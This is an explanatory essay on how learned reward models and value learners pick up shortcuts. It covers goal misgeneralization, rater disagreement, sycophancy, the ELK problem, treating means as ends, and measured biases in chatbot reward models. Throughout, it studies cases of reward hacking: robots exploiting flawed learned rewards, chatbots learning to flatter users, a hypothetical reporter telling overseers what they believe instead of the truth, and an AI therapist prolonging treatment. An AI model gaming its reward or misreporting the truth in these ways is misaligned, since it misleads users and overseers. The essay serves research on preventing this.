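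Pairwise comparisons also fail to show how preferences are correlated across a population. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits the group evenly, as if everyone had ranked the answers at random. But if people choose the best of all three, B gets no votes in the divided group and a third of the votes in the random one. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that no amount of pairwise data can reveal correlations of this type, but best-of-three choices can.

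### Why training tends to pick the easy feature

This leaves open which of the tied rules a network will learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, is the standard account of what tends to happen. They define a shortcut as a rule that passes a held-out test but fails on cases from a different distribution, where the intended rule would still work.

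In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance. It had learned where the objects were and apparently nothing useful about their shape.

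At least three rules fit the training pictures. A network could classify them by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People normally use shape, but nothing in the data favours it. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned the position rule. So networks with different designs can learn different rules from the same pictures.

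A small calculation shows how gradient descent comes to favour the easy feature. Suppose a learner has one weight for smiling and one for faring well, both starting at zero. Both features always match the label in training, but smiles are easier to see than signs of welfare, so the smile signal has a strength of 3 and the welfare signal a strength of 1. Each training step raises a weight in proportion to the strength of its signal multiplied by the probability that the learner still assigns to the wrong label.

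The weight for smiling therefore grows three times as fast. Since its signal is also three times as strong, smiling contributes nine times as much to the score. When the learner gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the score is about 4.6, of which 4.14 comes from smiling and 0.46 from welfare. By then the probability of the wrong label has fallen from 50% to 1%, so each update to the weights is a fiftieth of its original size. The weight for welfare has almost stopped growing, although the learner could have reached the same accuracy from welfare alone.

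Learning an easy feature removes the error that would have driven the model to learn a harder one. Researchers call this gradient starvation, and they call the broader tendency to learn simple rules simplicity bias.

If this learner is shown a smiling machine that does not fare well, the score is 4.14 − 0.46 = 3.68, so it assigns a probability of about 97.5% to the machine being good. Longer training on the same examples makes this worse, because both weights grow while their nine-to-one ratio stays the same. By the time the learner assigns 99.9% probability to the correct labels in its training cases, it assigns 99.6% to the machine being good.

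Real networks are more complicated, since their features form during training and interact. But Geirhos and colleagues list several influences that also push them towards simple rules. With the usual loss function, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and gradient descent favours simple functions. A large learning rate, meaning bigger changes to the weights at each step, leads the network to patterns that many examples share, while a small one makes it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise. Training several networks and comparing them is not a reliable check either. According to Lee and colleagues, each network still tends to rely on the simple features, so they may all make the same mistake.

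The shortcuts researchers found in practical systems were often hard to foresee. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from the share of that hospital's patients who had pneumonia. Image classifiers of the time also relied heavily on texture, so they labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

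Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour. That was odd because rats see colour poorly.

These findings are old, and the networks were small by 2026 standards. But in 2020 Geirhos and colleagues saw little sign that size would solve the problem. Larger data sets usually still contained shortcuts, and so did the tasks used to test early pretrained language models. One such model, BERT, did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument partly by relying on the word "not".

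Pretraining could still change which features are easy to learn. A network that starts from random weights has to learn a representation of welfare from faint signals in the training pictures, whereas a model pretrained on a large part of the internet may already have something close to one. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple patterns, which suggests that scale does not remove this bias. But if the intended rule has become simple for a large model, the same bias could make the model more likely to learn that rule.

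### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

A system can also learn the wrong rule from a correct reward. The best-known case is an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always on the right, so "run to the right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour and earned the same reward. The agent learned to run to the right, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) cites the experiment as an example of how a misleading correlation in training can make an agent pursue the wrong goal.

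CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, but the policy learned a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

Chen and colleagues study what they call reward confusion, an error in the reward model. In one simulated task, an agent has to reach a particular square while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the square and stays there, calm water accompanies success, so a reward model trained on comparisons of such recordings may learn to reward calm water. A policy trained on that reward model can get a high score by standing still anywhere.

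Results varied widely between runs. In a version of the task with lava on the way, the researchers trained the standard method five times, and the resulting policies earned an average true reward of 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues attributed differences in performance mainly to how often the learned reward relied on the wrong feature. Some runs learned the intended rule and others the shortcut, as one would expect when the data fit both and small chance differences in training determine which is learned.

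The two kinds of error need different repairs. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the existing reward reflects the failure, and more training on levels with the coin in other places should correct it. An agent that stands still with a glass of calm water earns a high score from the faulty reward model. More training on that model strengthens the mistake, and a graph of the agent's reward looks like progress. To find the error, someone has to watch what the agent does or collect comparisons in which calm water and success do not occur together.

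Both problems arise when a chatbot is trained with a reward model. Several reward models can fit the human comparisons equally well, and even if training happens to produce the right one, several policies can score equally well under it on the training prompts.

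## What if the labels themselves are ambiguous?

Labels for new kinds of cases would improve the toy data set of thriving people and rubble, because each new kind would rule out some of the wrong rules. This helps only if a label shows what the person who gave it valued. An ambiguous label does not show which value, whose standard or whose error produced it, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

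### Raters with different standards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of what happens when raters differ. A company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers are well off and prefer answers about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

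The rater's income is hidden context, meaning information that affects the label but the reward model never receives. The instructions a rater followed can also be hidden context, and so can the rater's identity, because developers usually pool many people's labels anonymously.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labels are ambiguous, ordinary preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This happens because the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when each option's predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, equals its actual one. So an option with a higher average win rate gets a higher score, provided that every pair appears equally often in the data and training can set each score freely.

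In the table, 80% of the customers are well off, and the chatbot can give three kinds of advice.

| Advice | Value to a well-off student | Value to a poorer student | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pell Grant | 3 | 30 | 8.4 | 20% |
| Essay writing | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Campus life | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% |

Advice on the grant has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks it last. No method could have found the averages from these comparisons. If the grant advice were worth 6 to a poorer student instead of 30, every student would make the same choices, but its average value would be 3.6, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover average values from comparisons with hidden context.

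Average value may not be the right target, though. Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students here but would also limit the influence of a small group of fanatics. Borda count and average value produce the same ranking if the hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option, as it might when raters are just careless.

Under Borda count, the order of two options can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of customers like essay advice best, then the grant, then campus life, and the other 40% like the grant best, then campus life, then essay advice. If customers compare only the grant and essay advice, essay advice wins with 60%. Once campus life is included, the grant wins 40% of its comparisons with essay advice and all of those with campus life, an average of 70%. Essay advice wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two,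 so the grant now ranks first. The fitted scores are about 0.3 for the grant, 0 for essay advice and −1.2 for campus life. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of customers prefer the grant to essay advice, when only 40% do.

Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% pretended to like the grant least, essay advice would win again, with 60% against 50% for campus life and 40% for the grant.

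The instructions given to raters affect what a reward model learns. In HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic, half of the comparisons come from raters who chose the more helpful and honest answer, and half from raters who chose the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness labels for 3.7%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model scored the more helpful answer higher only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

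The paper's remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters applied different standards. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the better of their two versions gave the harmful answer the higher score for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method does not need a record of which instruction each rater followed.

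*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a more recent paper from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), compared HH-RLHF with two other data sets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public site for comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The researchers counted how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, then subtracted how often it agreed less. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the result was +23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the stakes went from low to high, the overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

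The data sets contain different questions and answers, so differences between the raters cannot explain all of the variation. Still, a developer who trains on "human preferences" should expect the result to depend a good deal on who gave them and what those people thought they were judging.

The same rater may also judge differently at different times. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift what raters prefer. Suppose 60% of rested raters prefer a thorough answer to a short one, but only 30% of exhausted raters do, and half of the labels come from exhausted raters. The thorough answer then wins 45% of the comparisons, so the reward model ranks it below the short one. Collecting more labels would make the 45% estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of exhaustion. Checking whether raters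 agree with each other would not expose the problem either if they all work under the same conditions.

The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. Most public evidence about strain concerns people who review harmful content, and much less concerns people who compare a chatbot's answers. The evidence for lasting differences between raters is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which annotators' beliefs and identities influenced which texts they labelled as toxic.

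### Labels that record what looks good

Even raters who agree completely can label only what they can see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Developers use it to search for plans whose predicted pictures look good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras, so the picture shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, which the developers want to extract.

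One idea is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People watch videos of simple situations and answer the questions themselves to provide labels. At least two rules fit these labels. The reporter could translate the prediction model's internal information into a true answer, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that.

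The two rules give different answers only when the person is wrong. For example, if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the true answer is "no", but the person would believe it is "yes".

A label for the missing case would have helped in the toy example of the smiling machine, but here it can do harm. If the photograph trick gets into the training data unnoticed, the rater will label it "yes", which counts against the rule that reports the truth. A reporter that predicts the rater's belief fits every label, including the mistaken ones, because the rater's belief produced them.

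Asking the system whether it is honest does not help, because a system that reports the truth and one that reports what the questioner is likely to believe would both answer "yes". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates this with an imaginary conversation.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, later held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to favour reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the prediction model's internal state. A reporter could defeat this proposal by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, then answering as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary as much as the proposal requires but would not follow the truth. If predicting a person's beliefs is also much simpler than translating the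 internal information, a preference for simple rules favours the wrong reporter.

Chatbots already have a milder form of this problem called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A rater who shares a user's false belief will probably rate the answer that confirms it higher.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer predicted raters' choices in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the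 probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

In another test, crowd workers chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with a misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They had no internet access and did not play the part of the mistaken user. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. Some preference for sycophantic answers therefore probably comes from raters who cannot tell which answer is true rather than from a liking for flattery, but both produce the same label.

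A small bias in the labels can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse pairs of answers in which one agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and this average is positive, the reward model scores the agreeing answers higher on average.

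Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and the original chatbot agrees half the time. With a weak penalty for drifting from the original model (β = 0.1), the trained chatbot agrees 88% of the time.

Even a reward model that favours corrections on average can train a chatbot to agree more often. Suppose the chatbot has ten equally likely ways to agree. Nine of them win 55% of their comparisons with a correction, and the tenth, an absurd answer, wins only 5%. The average log-odds is about −0.11, so very gentle training makes the chatbot agree slightly less often. With stronger training (β = 0.1), however, the chatbot drops the absurd answer, keeps the nine plausible ones and agrees 87% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that under strong optimisation the highest-scoring answers can outweigh the average. They also found that existing reward models favoured agreement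 on average for about 30–40% of the test prompts.

Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions. If they are right, having someone else rate the answers would be an easy way to reduce the bias, though the workers in Sharma's test were independent of the user and still made mistakes.

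Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude from the data from Meta that the claim that raters teach chatbots to flatter is too broad. Across all claims, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was also often largest when the user was right. But they point out that a model that is rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may still learn to agree in general, and that even a small overall preference can grow during training.

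A thumbs-up is a very ambiguous label, because it may mean that the answer was true, useful or pleasant to read. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

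OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial measured the same kind of approval as the thumbs-up ratings, so it could hardly reveal that approval was the wrong target. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. It is unclear how much of the failure came from the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

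### Means mistaken for ends

A sincere, well-informed label can still record a preference for something the rater wants only as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant is learning her tastes. Her choice could mean that she enjoys vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook them more often, or that she dislikes them but wants to stay healthy, in which case it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

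Marklund and colleagues show that confusing the two can be harmful, because a machine rewarded for the steps towards a goal may not move towards the goal. Their example has only three situations, which can be illustrated with a robot that searches for gold, digs for it and collects it. Searching earns nothing, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a place to dig. Digging loses 1 point per step. From there the robot can either keep digging or collect gold worth 20 points, after which it has to search again.

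The best policy is to move on every time. The robot then spends about 98% of its time searching and earns an average of 0.19 points per step. The worst policy is to keep digging forever, which loses 1 point per step.

People comparing short recordings of the robot might prefer one that ends at a place to dig over one that ends in empty desert, because they expect gold to follow. They are judging the value of the final situation, which includes the rewards likely to follow. The usual training method treats their preferences as based only on the total reward within each recording. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each recording covers a single step and the comparisons connect all the situations, then with unlimited data the reward model learns the values, up to a constant, instead of the rewards.

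| Situation | True reward | Learned reward, with searching set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching | 0 | 0 |
| Digging | −1 | 18.6 |
| Collecting gold | 20 | 19.8 |

A robot trained on the learned rewards has no reason to collect the gold. It gets 18.6 points for every step of digging, whereas collecting would add 19.8 points once and then require about a hundred steps of searching that earn no points. So it keeps digging, which is the worst policy under the true rewards.

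Partial confusion can cause the same failure. Suppose the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value, in proportions 1 − k and k. With the numbers above, the robot digs for ever once k exceeds about 6%. By the paper's main theorem, the same thing happens for any fixed k above zero if the gold is valuable enough and the search long enough.

The theorem covers only this three-situation example, but the paper identifies two properties that probably make other environments vulnerable. The first is that the machine can't often return to the situation people want. The second is that it can stay indefinitely in a promising situation with little real reward. The video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, has both properties. In a 2018 experiment with learned rewards, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

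Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on transcripts of good therapy may give high scores to the one-minute exercises. Because a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, the AI therapist could score best by repeating the short exercises indefinitely. A company would surely notice and fix this particular case, but Marklund and colleagues worry that after each fix the system will still treat other means as ends.

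### Values mixed with mistakes

The Bradley–Terry formula treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. If a value learner treats systematic mistakes as random, it will learn the mistakes as if they were values.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate people's values from their mistakes. The natural solution, learning both together, therefore needs more than observations of behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns R into actions and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Even if an observer knew what the person would do in every situation,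 every possible reward function would still be compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn it into exactly those actions.

Suppose a rater always prefers honest answers to flattering ones. Three extreme readings fit.

| Reading | What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | Honesty (R) | Always picks what they want most |
| Anti-rational | Flattery (−R) | Always picks what they want least |
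| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Picks the honest answer out of fixed habit |

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings of the rater all predict the same choices, so more labels of this kind could not tell them apart. A machine designed to give the rater what they want would be honest under the rational reading, would flatter them under the anti-rational one, and could do anything under the indifferent one.

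Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not exclude the anti-rational reading, even though nobody would take that reading seriously. They measure simplicity by program length, as Goldblum and colleagues do. A program can turn any reading into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. This takes very little code, so the two readings are about equally simple.

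Simplicity also favours the extreme readings over a sensible one. Any reading has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The extreme readings are almost as simple as the description because they add only a short statement to it. The rational reading adds "the person wants whatever the person does", which implies that a gambler who keeps chasing losses wants to lose money.

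A sensible reading would be that the rater values honesty but tends to fall for a confident tone late in the day. This reading has to specify which choices were mistakes and how serious they were, which takes extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the need for extra information but don't prove it. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that even one person's view can differ between occasions. Their result also depends on the programming language, as simplicity did in Goodman's riddle, so they restrict it to languages that can express basic operations briefly.

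Developers already exclude the anti-rational and indifferent readings, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people usually choose what they value more. The realistic danger is that a learner mistakes a bias for a value. For example, Sharma's crowd workers who chose a persuasive falsehood may have wanted agreeable answers, or they may have wanted the truth and failed to recognise it. A machine should give them opposite answers in these two cases.

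Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to produce these judgements, so people must share further assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The researchers call these normative assumptions. A value learner that starts with a few of them might be able to learn the rest from data.

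How much an observer can learn about a person's preferences depends on what it assumes about that person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a person who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, which is a modest assumption, the observer can do nearly as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But the researchers prove that, under this assumption alone, no method can reliably work out how much more the person likes thrillers than comedies.

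If we assume that a person's choices come to follow a known formula like Bradley–Terry, we can calculate how much more they value one option than another. For example, if they end up choosing thrillers 88% of the time and comedies 12%, thrillers score about 2 points higher. A system that only recommends films could manage with a weaker assumption, but the machine in Soares's paper, which ranks all outcomes, needs a stronger one.

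Stronger assumptions are also more likely to be false. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) considers it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the relationship between human preferences and behaviour. Some error is therefore unavoidable, so it matters whether a small error in the model of people leads to a small or a large error in the inferred values. For each standard model, Skalse derives the exact conditions under which people can depart from it without making the inferences faulty. Whether modest assumptions are enough depends on whether real people's behaviour meets those conditions.

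## Do trained reward models take shortcuts?

Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of shortcuts in learned reward models, using simulated robots. More recent audits examine reward models for chatbots. Classifiers of moral judgements test the learning of human values more directly, because their labels are verdicts about right and wrong.

### Accurate reward models, badly behaved robots

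The study used three main tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm must touch a target with its tip. In the second task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward function, so the researchers could train one policy on the true reward and another on the learned reward, then compare them.

The recordings came from a policy that was already good at the task, with some of its actions replaced by random ones. The share replaced varied from none to all, so the 324 recordings ranged from expert to very poor. Pairing every recording with every other gave 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 training comparisons, but these reused the same 324 recordings, so the data were much less varied than the number of comparisons suggests. The held-out test consisted of 1,770 pairs made from 60 further recordings.

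| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | Success of the policy trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reward models had not simply memorised their data, since they did about as well on held-out pairs as on training pairs. Reinforcement learning was not at fault either, because it found behaviour that the reward model scored highly. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 points under that reward, while the much better policy scored only 124.

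For the feeding robot, nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. The intended rule was −|d|, which rewards being close to the mouth from either direction, but the reward model learned something closer to −d. Both rules give −10 at 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 at the mouth, but at 20 cm behind it the intended rule gives −20 and the learned one gives +20. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

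The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. In the training recordings, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly matters while speeds stay in their usual range. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.1 points and speeds in the recordings differ by about 2 units. Speed then changes the score by about 0.2 points in the recordings, but it adds 50 points for an arm spinning at 500 units. When the folded arm wasn't spinning, the reward model correctly scored it below an arm that had reached the target.

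Removing irrelevant features such as joint speed from the reward model's input greatly improved the Reacher policy. It didn't help the feeding robot, whose reward model had misused a relevant feature, the position of the spoon. A reward model can therefore still learn a shortcut after a developer removes every irrelevant feature.

Hiding a relevant feature can be just as harmful. In another version of the feeding experiment, the reward model received all the relevant information and the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the researchers hid the food from the reward model, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't see the food. Success rates also depend heavily on the set-up, since the main experiment on the same task gave 60.3% rather than 97.3%.

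Tien and colleagues then made the simulated judge less reliable, for example by flipping 10% of the labels at random or by skipping pairs in which both recordings were poor. The policies became much worse, while the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. When the judge skipped poor pairs, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge. Some reward models with 99.5% test accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that had learned from fewer comparisons.

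Larger reward models did not reliably help. In one comparison, the larger network was closer to the true reward on the training recordings but further from it on the behaviour the policy later produced.

More data did help in a running task called HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the poor policy trained on it above the good one. With 7,140 it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the good policy higher. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, an input the reward model received directly.

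In the itch-scratching task, by contrast, a proper scratch requires contact with the right spot, movement since the last contact and limited force. The reward model had all the information it needed to identify one, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no irrelevant features. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether the robot had just scratched, which made the intended rule easier to learn.

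These networks were small and a computer generated the preferences, so the results are weak evidence about how often a chatbot's reward model fails. They do show that a reward model can be more than 90% accurate and still fail almost completely, even when the labels are perfect.

A few counterexamples in the data may not stop a reward model from taking a shortcut. In three of the six tasks in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the incidental feature accompanied the goal in about 90% of training levels instead of all of them. In one of these tasks, an agent had to pick up a key, which was usually yellow, while the other objects usually had different colours. Across the benchmark, standard preference learning was still fairly likely to reward the incidental feature.

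### Why the held-out test misses the fault

A held-out test of a reward model covers only the training distribution, and optimising a policy for higher scores may take it outside that distribution. A short calculation shows when a small test error still guarantees good behaviour.

Let r(x) be the true reward of an outcome x, r̂(x) the learned reward, and D(x) the probability of x in the training distribution. The average error is

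ε = the average of |r̂(x) − r(x)| when x is drawn from D.

Let π(x) be the probability that a policy π produces outcome x, and let C(π) be the largest value of π(x)/D(x). C(π) is the greatest factor by which the policy makes any outcome more common than it was in training. The average error on the outcomes the policy produces is then at most C(π) × ε.

Call the policy with the highest learned reward π̂ and the one with the highest true reward π*. The learned reward can underrate π* by at most C(π*) × ε and overrate π̂ by at most C(π̂) × ε. Since π̂ scores at least as high as π* under the learned reward,

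true reward of π* − true reward of π̂ ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) × ε.

If every possible outcome has a probability of at least m in the training distribution, then C is at most 1/m and the loss is at most 2ε/m. A low enough error therefore guarantees good behaviour, but how low depends on the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 point only if the average error is below 0.0000005.

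Unless the training data adequately covers the outcomes a policy can choose, no average error above zero is small enough to guarantee a good choice. Suppose the best outcome is worth 10 points, and the reward model is right about everything except one worthless outcome, which it scores at 11. If this outcome makes up a millionth of the training distribution, the average error is only 0.000011. A policy that maximizes the model's score will still choose the worthless outcome and get 0 points instead of 10.

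An actual test is even less sensitive, because it contains a limited number of cases. Suppose one recording in a thousand had shown the spoon behind the head. A test set of 60 recordings would have about a 6% chance of containing at least one of these. If it contained one, that recording would appear in 59 of the 1,770 pairs, so getting all 59 wrong would lower the accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points.

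For a chatbot, the penalty for drifting from the original model restores part of the guarantee. If the learned scores span a range of R points, the best policy under a penalty of strength β makes each answer at most exp(R/β) times as probable as it was under the original model. With R = 5 and β = 1, that factor is 148, so a reward model with an average error of 0.001 on the original model's answers has an average error of at most 0.15 on the trained policy's answers. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the bound on the error too loose to be useful.

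The penalty also has to measure drift correctly. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty on their robots that used a fixed classifier to estimate how far the behaviour had moved from the training recordings. The policies exploited errors in the classifier as well, and the results got worse.

Tien and colleagues also tested whether the mistakes would correct themselves. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded the latest policy, added correct comparisons of those recordings to the data and continued training. The policies remained poor even though the test error remained very low. This counts somewhat against Gwern's suggestion that such problems limit themselves, though Tien and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

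### What reward models for chatbots respond to

A reward model for language is exposed to many more incidental features than one for a robot arm. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five openly released reward models. Four were recent, including three from the Skywork family, and the fifth was a 2023 model based on the DeBERTa network.

The test for length used primary-school maths problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the unpadded correct answers. A reward model that ignores length should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

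| Reward model | Chooses the correct answer when it is concise | Chooses the correct answer when it is padded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when they were of similar length, but it did very well when the correct ones were longer. On a test that contained only the padded answers, it would look like the best of the five models.

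The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and as a result the models penalize length so strongly that they score some wrong answers above longer correct ones. Part of the drop in scores for padded answers may be reasonable, since a language model wrote the padding and readers may dislike it too. But a reader who wants the right answer would still choose the long correct one.

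How confident an answer sounded had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the newer models.

The models mostly scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. On the maths problems, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. Developers might defend some penalty on hedging because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one, but the same argument implies that a hesitant wrong answer is better than a confident wrong one. In the earlier example of a reward model that divides its weight between accuracy and confidence, these models would have a substantial weight on confidence.

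The order of the options also affected accuracy. In one test, the question listed the possible answers in a sentence, with the correct one either first or last. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed between the two positions by 24.3 points on maths problems but by only 1.8 on a broad test of academic knowledge, so an audit of one subject can miss a bias that is large in another. DeBERTa tended to favour the last option, and the newer models the first.

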